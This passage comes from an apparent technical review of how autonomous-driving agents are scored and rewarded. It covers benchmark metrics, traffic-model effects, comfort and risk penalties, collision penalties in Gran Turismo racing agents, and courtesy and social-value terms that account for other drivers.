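| Score | Collisions | Near-misses | Comfort | Progress compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 | All | None | Nobody's | Full route, speed of nearby traffic |
| nuPlan | At-fault only | Not with traffic behind | Ego vehicle's | Recorded human driver |
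| NAVSIM v1 | At-fault only | Not with traffic behind | Ego vehicle's | Estimated safe maximum |

In both nuPlan and NAVSIM, the comfort score depends only on the ego vehicle's own motion.

nuPlan's progress rule can penalise patience. An agent that covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered gets zero for the whole scene. If the human slipped through a junction ahead of a pedestrian and covered 50 m, an agent that waited and covered 9 m would get the same score as one that hit the pedestrian. The rule is there to stop agents from standing still, and most scenes probably leave room to yield and still pass. But the human sets the pace, and human drivers in the recordings often exceeded the speed limit, so a law-abiding agent can't always earn full marks for progress.

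*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced NAVSIM's second version, which replaces replayed traffic with reactive traffic. It keeps the at-fault and time-to-collision terms and adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Comfort now makes up a quarter of the weighted terms instead of a sixth. Both comfort checks still concern the ego vehicle. One compares its plan with its recent motion, and the other compares its successive plans.

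Many current tests still replay logged traffic. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (November 2026) evaluates agents on 12,146 such scenes. It also uses a harder test with 450 original scenes and 5,462 reactive continuations. Other drivers can brake in the reactive traffic, but no term in the score measures how hard they brake.

### Does the traffic model change the result?

The way a simulator models other drivers can greatly change the crash rate. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, trained agents to merge onto a main road in three kinds of simulated traffic. In the first, every driver followed the same rules with the same settings. In the second, the settings varied from driver to driver, including top speed, braking limit and preferred time gap, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The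 third, called high-fidelity traffic, came from a simulator in which nearby cars plan their own trajectories every half-second.

They then tested each agent in all three, with 1,000 runs per test. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Tested in | Trained in identical traffic | Trained in high-fidelity traffic | Trained in varied traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical traffic | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
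| High-fidelity traffic | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Varied traffic | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The agent trained among identical drivers looked nearly perfect with them but crashed in 44% of runs when the drivers changed. Varying the drivers' top speed in training mattered most. When Lin and colleagues fixed the top speed and varied everything else, the success rate in varied traffic was only 65%, compared with 92.5% when they fixed the time gap instead. The agents had apparently learned to depend on everyone driving at about 30 km/h.

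Heavier traffic had a similar effect on a separate motorway task. When the rate of cars entering the road rose from 0.14 to 0.20 per second, success fell from 98.9% to 66.5% for the agent trained among identical drivers, while the agent trained in varied traffic stayed at 99.9%. Lin and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the large ones.

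A higher success rate did not always come with a higher reward. In high-fidelity traffic, the merging agent trained among varied drivers crashed less than the one trained among identical drivers, yet its average reward was negative while the other's was positive. The reward also covered braking by the car behind, the merging car's jerk, its position in the gap and whether it stopped. The agent trained among varied drivers must have lost more points on at least one of these, but the results do not separate them. It could have been safer for everyone, or it could have crashed less while making the car behind brake more.

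*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests reactive traffic with a camera-based agent trained on recorded scenes. The agent learns to choose its path by imitation and its speed by reinforcement learning. A neural network predicts how the other vehicles would respond to the agent's plan.

To check whether these responses were realistic, they changed the ego vehicle's speed in 200 recorded situations, mostly by making it brake suddenly. The traffic predicted by their network ran into the ego vehicle in 70 cases, compared with 147 and 166 for the two alternatives they tested. A real driver would presumably avoid a crash in many of those 70 cases.

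One agent trained with recorded traffic throughout, while another switched gradually to reactive traffic near the end of training. In CARLA, the second agent had a driving score of 74.00, compared with 70.28 for the first, and 0.09 collisions per 100 m, compared with 0.20. However, the test had only ten routes, and routes in this benchmark are about 150 m long. If each agent drove each route once, the first had about three collisions and the second about one.

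The same ten routes show what each part of the reward contributed:

| Reward terms | Driving score | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the human's trajectory | 53.58 | 0.83 |
| As above, plus collision penalty | 63.54 | 0.41 |
| As above, plus lane-keeping | 67.26 | 0.21 |
| As above, plus progress | 74.00 | 0.09 |
| All except staying close to the human's trajectory | 65.66 | 0.31 |

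Collisions per 100 m fell after a progress reward was added. The progress reward was at most 1 point, while the penalty was 30 points for hitting a vehicle and 50 for hitting a pedestrian, so the agent had little incentive to risk a collision to travel further. A car that travels further also has a lower collision rate for the same number of collisions, which may explain part of the drop.

Gao and colleagues did not measure how hard other vehicles had to brake, but their results on all 220 routes show that a driving score can rise while comfort falls. *PerlAD* scored 78.70 for driving and 22.37 for smoothness, while the imitation-trained agent it was built on scored 44.54 and 48.63.

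Some agents score about the same in reactive and replayed traffic. Dauner and colleagues report scores of 92 and 93, respectively, for their largely rule-based nuPlan planner. It drives cautiously enough that it may seldom need other cars to react. But the similar scores are weak evidence that it treats other road users well, since neither includes braking by the cars behind it.

### Measures that would show the harm

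The most direct measure is the follower's deceleration. Researchers can run the same scene twice, once with the cut-in and once with the ego vehicle staying in its lane, and attribute the extra braking to the cut-in. This requires reactive traffic, and the result depends heavily on the model that drives the follower. In the original cut-in, highway-env's IDM follower brakes at 6 m/s². The braking needed to avoid a crash is much lower:

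required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

A driver closing at 3 m/s on a car 15 m ahead needs to brake at only 0.3 m/s² to avoid a collision, so they might just ease off the accelerator. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* includes this required deceleration among its standard measures. The measure works in log replay because it needs only the positions and speeds at the moment of the cut-in. It is zero when the gap isn't closing, so it misses a very tight cut-in at matched speed. Neither required nor actual deceleration captures a driver who swerves instead of braking.

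Time to collision would catch many more cut-ins if it also covered vehicles behind the agent. It is 5 seconds for the original cut-in and 1.5 seconds for the slower one. Like required deceleration, it would still miss a cut-in that leaves only a small gap if both vehicles are moving at the same speed.

The distance left after a cut-in does register those cases and is easy to measure in any simulator, but 15 m is generous in a traffic jam and short on a motorway. The follower's time headway accounts for speed but does not distinguish the two cut-ins, although the second closes the gap more than three times as fast, so time to collision is worth reporting too. None of these measures would detect an agent that speeds up to keep someone out of its lane.

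The tailgating measure that Rachum and colleagues propose uses the policy's probabilities instead of the gaps it leaves:

tailgating = average of (1 − probability of choosing "slower")

If an agent chooses "slower" with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three situations with a car close ahead, its score is 0.5. Because the situations stay the same, researchers can compare agents or follow one agent through training.

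But the measure counts a lane change as tailgating, even if the agent is moving over to get away from the car ahead. The result also depends on who chooses the situations and how. An agent that always keeps well back may never have been close to another car in training, so it could act arbitrarily in close situations and get a high score. A set of situations with 20 m gaps could miss an agent that only starts to tailgate at 10 m.

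Rachum and colleagues also describe measures that compare an agent's choices in two situations, and these measures would suit cut-ins. One could take the probability that the agent moves left when a car is close behind in the left lane, and subtract the probability that it does so when the lane is empty. A considerate agent should get a negative number. The standard highway-env agent would get zero because it cannot observe the car behind.

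## What changes when discomfort and near-misses are penalised?

Jerk, time headway and time to collision can be part of the reward as well as part of the test. The usual formulas look like this, where w is a weight the designer chooses:

| What the term penalises | Typical penalty |
|---|---|
| Jerk | w × jerk² |
| Hard acceleration or braking | w × (acceleration − limit), above the limit |
| Short headway | w × (minimum − headway), below the minimum |
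| Low time to collision | Fixed number of points below a threshold, or more points the lower it gets |

The first two terms concern the comfort of the ego vehicle's passengers, and only about a quarter of the papers in the CARLA review had any comfort term. The other two concern the ego vehicle's own risk of a crash, usually with the vehicle ahead.

Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed penalty for near-misses. Their highway agent lost 5 points if time to collision fell below 1.8 seconds, whether it fell to 1.7 or 0.2. It lost 50 points for a crash, so one near-miss was penalised as much as a 10% chance of crashing. The agent also lost 1 point for each lane change, and gained points for speed and 50 for reaching its goal.

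The agent chose only when to change lanes, while IDM set its speed. In tests with 5% measurement noise, the agent had no collisions in 100 episodes, compared with 8 for the lane-changing rule MOBIL. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the near-miss penalty helped. Alizadeh and colleagues did not train an agent without the penalty, and their agent had trained on noisy measurements, which could also explain the result.

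They also don't specify whether the penalty covers vehicles behind. If it does, it would apply to only the slower of the two cut-ins in the previous section.

### Does a smoother ride protect other people?

Gentler braking helps the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a 20 m gap, and the second driver takes one second to react. If the first car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the second has to brake at about 9.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is close to the limit for a good car on a dry road. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the second needs only about 3.2 m/s².

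Comfort penalties do much less to discourage cutting in. A car that holds its speed and moves 3.5 m sideways over four seconds needs a peak sideways acceleration of only about 1.4 m/s². Its passengers would barely notice, but in the earlier example, a cut-in at constant speed made the highway-env follower brake at 6 m/s².

Judging from the formula, a comfort penalty could even make some cut-ins worse. If the ego vehicle pulls out at 15 m/s into traffic doing 25 m/s, it needs about three seconds to match the traffic's speed at 3 m/s² and ten seconds at 1 m/s². A penalty on acceleration favours the gentler rate, which holds up the driver behind for longer.

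### What a passenger gets by asking for speed

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a system that lets the passenger choose how much comfort matters. A language model sorts a spoken request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm it. Separate trained agents handle fast and comfortable driving, and both obey the stop command.

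The agent drives in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a city road with one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a separate pedestrian crossing. Once a second, it can change its speed by up to 3 m/s.

| Reward term | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 2 s | 2 × ln(time / 2) | 2 × ln(time / 2) |
| Headway typical of human drivers | Up to about +2 | Up to about +1 |
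| Speed, as a share of the limit | Up to +3 | Up to +1.5 |
| Jerk | None | −jerk² |
| Speeding, running a red light, not yielding at a crossing, or stopping needlessly | −10 | −10 |
| Stopping correctly at a light or crossing | +2 | +2 |
| Collision | −50 | −50 |

The fast mode keeps every safety and traffic-rule term, drops the jerk penalty, and doubles the weights on speed and headway. Its time-to-collision penalty rises from 1.4 points at 1 second to 6 points at 0.1 seconds, so it becomes severe only when a crash is imminent.

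The headway term rewards the agent for following at a distance typical of human drivers in recorded traffic, and it peaks at about 1.26 seconds. Braoui and colleagues count the length of the vehicle ahead as part of that distance, so at 10 m/s behind a 5 m car, the reward is highest when the gap is 7.6 m, or 0.76 seconds by the usual definition. The fast mode therefore rewards the agent more for following quite closely.

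In 25 test runs per mode, neither agent had a collision. The fast agent averaged 4.51 m/s and the comfort agent 4.40 m/s, so the fast agent's passenger travelled about 2.5% faster. Average headway was 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 in comfort mode, which suggests that the comfort agent left the driver ahead considerably more room, although crawling inflates both headway averages.

The fast agent also braked and sped up again more often, which a driver behind it would have to cope with. Braoui and colleagues did not measure the effect on following vehicles, and the agent could not cut in front of others because there was only one lane.

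The jerk penalty in comfort mode is large enough to interfere with an emergency stop. At 9 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in 13.5 m and incurs a penalty of 18 points, 9 when the braking starts and 9 when it ends. Easing the brakes on and off reduces the penalty to 6 points but lengthens the stop to 22.5 m. Since the penalty for a collision is 50 points, the gentle stop scores better on these two terms unless it raises the chance of a crash by more than 24 percentage points. The time-to-collision penalty would lower that threshold somewhat, and the tests, which had no collisions, showed no sign that the agent took such risks.

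The stop command avoids this problem because its reward has no jerk term. The agent gains 2 points for each second it stands still, loses 50 for each second it fails to slow down, and loses nothing for braking hard. Leaving hard braking unpenalised makes sense in an emergency, but the agent cannot observe the vehicle behind, and the stop reward has no term for that vehicle.

### Penalising risk before contact

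In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate risk penalty at junctions without traffic lights. They did not penalise running out of time, because an agent that loses more points by waiting than by crashing could learn to crash. Their reward also penalises danger before a collision happens.

The risk to each nearby vehicle or obstacle has two equally weighted parts. One depends on fixed clearances of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The other depends on how both vehicles are moving. If only the lengthwise distance matters and both vehicles are heading the same way, the penalty in each part is

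penalty = [(gap / desired gap)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

This gives 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full desired gap.

For the moving part, the desired gap comes from a worst case in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle reacts late:

desired gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle accelerates at a = 6 m/s² for a reaction time of t = 0.3 seconds and then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at B = 8 m/s². If both are travelling at 6 m/s, the desired gap is 7.4 m, a headway of about 1.2 seconds. Unlike time to collision, this formula penalises tailgating when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed.

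When two vehicles' paths cross, Abouelazm and colleagues base the penalty on time to collision, assuming that both vehicles accelerate towards each other. The penalty starts below 7 seconds, rises to 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds. When several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

Risk and progress have equal weight in the reward. Driving at the top speed of 6 m/s adds 1 point per step, and the greatest possible risk subtracts 1. Speed control and lane-keeping have a weight of a quarter. Comfort has a weight of a sixteenth, so the comfort term is very unlikely to discourage an emergency stop.

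Three agents were trained in CARLA for the same number of steps and tested at junctions they had not seen. The first agent's reward covered traffic rules and progress. The second agent's reward added driving style (speed control and lane-keeping) and comfort, and the third's also added risk. All three had the same collision penalty, which grew with the speed of impact.

| Result | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
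|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, light traffic | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Collisions, medium traffic | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| Collisions, dense traffic | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road, light traffic | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Left the road, dense traffic | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Reached the goal, light traffic | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Reached the goal, dense traffic | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

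Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. That figure matches the average difference between the last two columns in percentage points. The fall is about 42% of the second agent's collisions.

In dense traffic, the safer agent covered 63% of its route on average, compared with 52% for the second agent, mainly because fewer of its drives ended early. Its average speed was slightly higher in light traffic and slightly lower in dense traffic, so it did not become safer by driving much more slowly.

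But in dense traffic it also left the road in 12.8% of runs, while the second agent never did. This new kind of failure offset about half of the reduction in collisions. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task. An agent that swerves off a real road to keep clear of a car could hit someone on the pavement.

The first two columns come closest to testing whether a comfort term protects other road users. Adding the style and comfort terms cut collisions by 7 points in light traffic but made almost no difference in dense traffic. This test is weak because comfort had a very low weight and the researchers added it together with the speed and lane-keeping terms.

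The risk formulas also give little protection to a driver behind the agent. The variable part covers the gap the agent needs behind a vehicle ahead, but not the gap a follower needs behind the agent, and the fixed 2 m clearance is too short to matter at most speeds. Abouelazm and colleagues did not report near-misses or how hard other vehicles braked. Even their best agent crashed in nearly two-fifths of runs in dense traffic.

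### Leaving room for the vehicle behind

Most automatic braking systems respond only to the vehicle ahead. Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained a controller that also accounts for the vehicle behind. It handles only acceleration and braking, and it observes the gaps, speeds and accelerations both ahead and behind.

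The reward, leaving out small constants, is

reward = constant − (front weight / front gap + rear weight / rear gap)

A crash incurs a large fixed penalty, such as 3,000 points. If the front and rear weights are equal, the controller scores best halfway between the vehicles ahead and behind. If the front weight is four times the rear weight, the best front gap is twice the rear gap. The reward has no term for speed or comfort.

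The benefit is easiest to see when a truck is following. Suppose a car, the ego vehicle and a truck are travelling in that order at 20 m/s and start braking together. The car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops in 26.7 m, while the truck brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 m. If the ego vehicle brakes as hard as the car, the gap to the truck shrinks by 13.3 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the gaps ahead and behind each shrink by 6.7 m.

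Chen and colleagues compared their controller with a simple combination of cruise control and emergency braking. That baseline holds its speed until the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 1.4 seconds, then brakes at 7.5 m/s². They ran 40,000 simulations with different braking rates for the vehicles ahead and behind, and counted any gap under 2 m as a collision. The baseline avoided a collision in 36.77% of the cases that left enough room to stop safely, and the trained controller did so in 99%.

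This is good evidence that a controller can learn to protect the vehicle behind when the reward includes the rear gap. The size of the improvement is less informative because the baseline is crude. A real adaptive cruise control system would start slowing gently well before an emergency. The experiment also changed the reward, the observations and the control method together, so it doesn't show how much the rear-gap term contributed.

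The learned controller sometimes drove strangely. When a truck cut in behind the ego vehicle as the car ahead began to brake, the controller accelerated towards the braking car before slowing down. This gave the truck more room and avoided a collision with either vehicle, but it would probably alarm the driver in front.

A controller that keeps a gap behind it may also still make the following vehicle brake hard. Chen and colleagues counted collisions but did not report how hard the following vehicle braked. Their controller cannot change lanes, so the tests did not show whether it would avoid cutting in front of another vehicle.

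### Penalising contact without making the agent timid

The best-documented attempt to balance progress against contact with other cars comes from a PlayStation racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to play it. In October 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52.

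Racing has different norms from road driving. Racing drivers are expected to overtake, and they may defend their position against someone trying to pass, whereas drivers on a motorway have no position to defend. Stewards also tolerate a little accidental contact, but on a motorway even light contact is a crash.

GT Sophy's progress reward was the distance it gained along the track at each step. With this reward alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a collision, instead of racing aggressively. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, which also encouraged the agent to defend its position.

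They used three penalties for contact:

- a fixed penalty for any collision, whoever caused it;
- a penalty for running into the car ahead, which rose with the square of the difference in speed;
- on the fastest track, an extra fixed penalty for collisions the agent had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

Raising only the collision penalty made the agent very timid. In an extreme example from Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), an agent with very large collision penalties pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

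The developers then tried penalising only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. A week before the first public race, in July 2021, the agents were pushing cars aside and blocking so aggressively that expert players expected them to be thrown out.

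Wurman and colleagues kept a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, and added larger penalties for the worst kinds. When they later removed parts of the collision penalty, the agents became noticeably more aggressive and had more questionable collisions. Test drivers and stewards judged these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

The fault rules in nuPlan and NAVSIM excuse most collisions from behind. They may work tolerably well as a test, but based on the racing work, an agent trained on them could learn to cut in and let itself be hit. This is an inference, because the racing researchers did not test those rules.

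Factors other than the reward also affected how timid GT Sophy was. According to Sony AI, larger networks and better information about nearby cars helped it drive close to opponents without touching them, so it could race confidently even when penalised for any contact.

GT Sophy's behaviour also depended on the opponents it trained against. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met GT Sophy, while those that practised against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Training against copies of itself also prepared the agent poorly for racing people, who may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than it expects, and it can then run into the back of them.

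The winning version of GT Sophy still made some contact. On the fastest track, its team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

GT Sophy is now a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, and Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) still calls sportsmanship the hardest problem in developing the agent. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based agent that matched GT Sophy's performance. This agent spent more time touching other cars than a human champion did on the same fast track, even though the team had picked a version with less contact than the champion's worst result.

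Language models can now write racing rewards, but they still have trouble balancing winning with good sportsmanship. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for rewards that would make an agent win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. They used the worst results among five GT Sophy agents to set limits on contact and time off the track. When a person commented on the best agent after each round, all ten final agents stayed within the limits, but only three did when a language model gave the comments.

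## Can the costs borne by other drivers be written into the reward?

Even with penalties for contact and short gaps, an agent often loses nothing when another driver has to brake hard to avoid it. Designers can penalize the agent for its effect on the other driver, most simply by subtracting points when that driver brakes. More ambitious designs base the reward partly on an estimate of how much worse off the agent has made another driver, or give the agent a share of that driver's own reward.

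### The politeness factor

Traffic researchers were already putting a price on other drivers' braking in 2007, when Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published the lane-changing rule MOBIL. Apart from its limit on how hard the new follower may have to brake, a driver changes lane if

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Each gain is a change in acceleration, and p is the politeness factor. The new follower is the car that would end up behind the driver, and the old follower is the car behind now.

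Suppose a lane change would let a driver accelerate by an extra 1 m/s², make the new follower slow by 1.5 m/s² and leave the old follower unaffected. MOBIL multiplies the followers' changes in acceleration by a politeness factor, p, and adds the result to the driver's own gain. The driver changes lanes if the total exceeds a threshold, typically 0.2 m/s². The total is 1 m/s² when p is 0 and 0.25 m/s² when p is 0.5, so the driver changes lanes in both cases. When p is 1, the total is −0.5 m/s² and the driver stays in lane. Typical values of p run from 0 to 0.5, so a MOBIL driver usually gives someone else's braking at most half the weight of their own.

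According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, the politeness factor stops drivers from changing lanes for a marginal advantage when this would obstruct someone. It also lets a "pushy" driver get a slower one ahead to move over, because the formula includes the gain to the car behind in the lane the slower driver leaves.

MOBIL compares accelerations at a single moment. A trained agent tries to maximise its return over the whole manoeuvre, so if the reward penalises the follower's braking, the agent can learn to speed up before pulling out, or to wait.

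### Losing points when someone brakes

In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) trained agents to merge where two roads meet at a fixed point. The agents followed set paths and controlled only their speed. An agent lost 5 points if it caused another agent to brake hard. The group's joint reward also lost 1 point for every sudden brake within 50 m of the merge point, whoever was responsible.

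The five-point penalty for forcing another driver to brake hard is large in this reward. A collision loses the agent 5 or 10 points, depending on which road has priority, and getting through safely earns it between 5 and 20, depending on how cooperative it is meant to be. The discount factor is 0.9 and the agents make five decisions a second, so from five seconds away even the 20-point reward is worth only about 1.4 points. At that distance, an agent would lose more by forcing someone to brake hard than it could gain by getting through.

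Hu and colleagues tested the agent in 100 random scenes, with copies of the trained policy driving the other cars. They counted a scene as a "perfect success" if every car got through and none lost points, so scenes where a car was forced to brake hard did not count.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | No crash | Perfect success | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agent | 100% | 95% | 17.5 m/s |
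| Agent trained only among rule-following cars | 93% | 64% | 13.8 m/s |
| IDM, watching only its own road | 80% | 12% | 17.0 m/s |
| IDM, also watching the other road | 94% | 57% | 14.5 m/s |

The gap between 95% and 12% is far too big to be chance, and the fully trained agent was no slower. But it had trained with the policy that drove the other cars, and neither version of IDM was designed for that policy. Hu and colleagues did not train a version without the 5-point penalty, so the table does not show how much the penalty contributed.

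The agent trained among rule-following cars always gave way when merging, which held up the cars behind it.

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2022), in *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split*, used a penalty that grows with the braking. Their agent drove a simulated plug-in Toyota Prius onto a single-lane motorway. Every tenth of a second, it lost

0.015 × (follower's braking / 4.5 m/s²)

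If the follower brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, the agent loses 0.2 points, a fifth of the penalty for a collision. The agent also loses points when the ego vehicle's jerk exceeds 3 m/s³. The penalty for a tenth of a second of jerk at 10 m/s³ is about the same as for a tenth of a second of braking at 3 m/s² by the follower, so a jolt to the passenger and firm braking by another driver count about equally in the reward.

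The agent had no collisions in 12,831 test merges. It pulled in ahead of the nearest car behind it in more than 90% of them, which Lin, McPhee and Azad call possibly aggressive. Merging ahead is rude only if the gap is small, as it often was here. Cars entered the motorway about every two seconds on average, so a car that merged midway between two others would leave the follower a time headway of about 0.8 seconds.

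In one test merge they describe in detail, the follower braked very gently. They don't give the follower's average braking across all merges, and they note that the amount depends on the settings of IDM, which drove the follower. In the same merge, the agent ended up closer to the car ahead than to the follower. They attribute this partly to the braking penalty, which gives the agent a reason to move away from the follower. This leaves the driver ahead with a car closer behind, which the reward discourages only through a separate term for staying in the middle of the gap.

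In highway-env's merge task, the ego vehicle is already on the motorway and other vehicles join from a ramp. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists reward weights of 0.2 for speed, 0.1 for keeping right, −0.05 for a lane change and −1 for a collision. It also lists a weight of −0.5 for a term labelled an "altruistic penalty" in the source code, which applies when a vehicle in the merging lane is going slowly. At full strength, this penalty exceeds the maximum combined reward for speed and lane position, so the agent has a strong incentive to make room.

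The penalty covers only vehicles in the merging lane. If the agent makes room by moving left in front of a faster car, it loses 0.05 points for changing lanes but nothing for making that car brake.

These penalties can also punish the agent for slowdowns it did not cause. A follower may brake because of a queue further ahead, and a merging car may be slow because its driver is hesitant. Penalties that the agent could not have avoided make the reward noisier and can teach it to keep away from other cars in general.

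### What would have happened otherwise?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, deal with this by charging the car only for inconvenience that it adds. They define the courtesy term as

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The other driver's cost rises when they have to leave their preferred speed, drive less smoothly or get close to other cars. The car minimises its own cost plus a courtesy cost, which is based on the other driver's cost and multiplied by a weight λ.

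If a driver's cost is 2 on a clear road and 7 when the ego vehicle cuts in, the courtesy cost of the cut-in is 5. If a queue ahead would have raised the driver's cost to 7 anyway, the courtesy cost is zero, although a simple penalty on the driver's braking would still apply.

The formula never goes below zero, so the car earns no bonus for leaving someone better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, the psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

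The result depends on the alternative, and they try three:

- the car is not on the road at all;
- the car does whatever is best for the other driver;
- the car carries on as it was.

For a simple lane change, all three comparisons give the same answer, because the other driver would have kept going undisturbed. They differ when a human driver wants to turn right at a junction while the autonomous car approaches from the left, going straight. If the human's inconvenience is measured against an empty road or a perfectly helpful car, going first would add to it, so the autonomous car slows down and lets them turn. It goes first if the comparison is with a car that carries on, because doing so adds no inconvenience.

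Carrying on is the closest of the three to how priority usually works, since drivers on a main road don't normally stop for everyone who wants to join it. One weakness, judging from the formula, is that a car already tailgating someone can continue without a courtesy penalty, because the alternative includes the same tailgating.

Sun and colleagues tested courtesy in a planner rather than a trained agent. With no weight on courtesy, the car merged into a small gap and the simulated human braked. As this weight increased, the car left more room, until the human could keep a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed and merged behind the human. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across the path of an oncoming driver, who had to brake, while the courteous car waited.

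These tests show that the term works as intended when the car knows the other driver's cost function exactly, as the planner assumes. On a real road, the car would have to estimate that function. During training, a simulator could compare the same scene with and without the ego vehicle, but the comparison would still require a good measure of how the other driver feels about braking, waiting or being followed closely.

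Sun and colleagues argue that courtesy matters more as planners get better at predicting how people will respond, because leaving something out of the cost function then does more damage.

### Are human drivers courteous?

They also checked whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 left lane changes on a California motorway from NGSIM, a collection of vehicle trajectories filmed from tall buildings, and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two cost functions to 100 of them. Both functions covered speed, comfort, progress towards the new lane and distance to nearby cars, and one also included courtesy.

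On the other 53 lane changes, the version with courtesy planned paths significantly closer to the ones people had driven, and it also better matched the gap they left for the driver behind. The improvement held on lane changes the model hadn't been trained on, so it wasn't just the closer fit to training data that an extra term always gives.

The reason for the better fit is less clear. Adding courtesy also raised the weight on jerk by a factor of about 115 and cut the weight on speed to about a hundredth of its former value. A car whose reward puts much more weight on smoothness and much less on speed would merge more gently even without a courtesy term. People may also leave room more out of caution than courtesy, because they don't want to be hit from behind.

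Even a model that fit human driving perfectly would not determine how courteous an automated car should be. Sun and colleagues warn that people may not want a car to follow a model of human drivers. They suggest that designers could set λ above the human level, particularly when the car has no passengers to delay.

### Giving the agent a share of others' reward

Courtesy gives the car no credit for helping. Social value orientation (SVO) does, by mixing the agent's own reward with the reward of the people around it:

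reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × others' reward

The angle φ comes from social psychology, where researchers use it to describe how people divide resources between themselves and others. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 45° it weights both equally, and at 90° it counts only the reward of others. The relative weight on others is tan(φ), so at about 27° the agent gives others half the weight it gives itself.

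Equal weight means little until someone has chosen the two rewards and their units. The merging agents that Poots trained use these formulas, with distances in metres and speeds in m/s:

own reward = speed / 13 − (4/13) × excess over the speed of the car ahead

others' reward = (15/389) × gap − (6/13) × distance from the middle of the gap − (8/13) × shortfall from the speed of the car behind

Suppose an agent on a ramp has three choices, all invented for illustration. It can squeeze into a 20 m gap, 5 m off centre, among cars doing 26 m/s, and match their speed. It can wait for a 50 m gap in traffic doing 24 m/s, match that speed and merge in the middle. Or it can race to the middle of a 70 m gap, arriving at 28 m/s behind a car doing 24 m/s.

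| Choice | Own reward | Others' reward | Total at 0° | Total at 45° | Total at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze in | 2.00 | −1.54 | 2.00 | 0.33 | −1.54 |
| Wait and match speed | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 2.67 | 1.93 |
| Race to the largest gap | 0.92 | 2.70 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 2.70 |

The selfish agent squeezes in, the balanced one waits, and the fully altruistic one speeds to the largest gap, where it has to brake to avoid hitting the car ahead. Braking there could also disturb the driver behind, but the formula for others' reward has no term for approaching the car ahead too fast.

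### Too much altruism

Something similar happened in the simulations. Poots's 45° agent is the equal-weight agent compared earlier with the selfish one, and some of its advantage disappeared at 90°.

| Result over 100 merges | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges with under 10 s to collision with the car ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Merges far from the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

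The ego vehicle was the one that braked in four of the seven cases of hard braking at 90°. With only 100 merges, chance could explain the difference between 2 and 7, but not the difference between 6 and 36.

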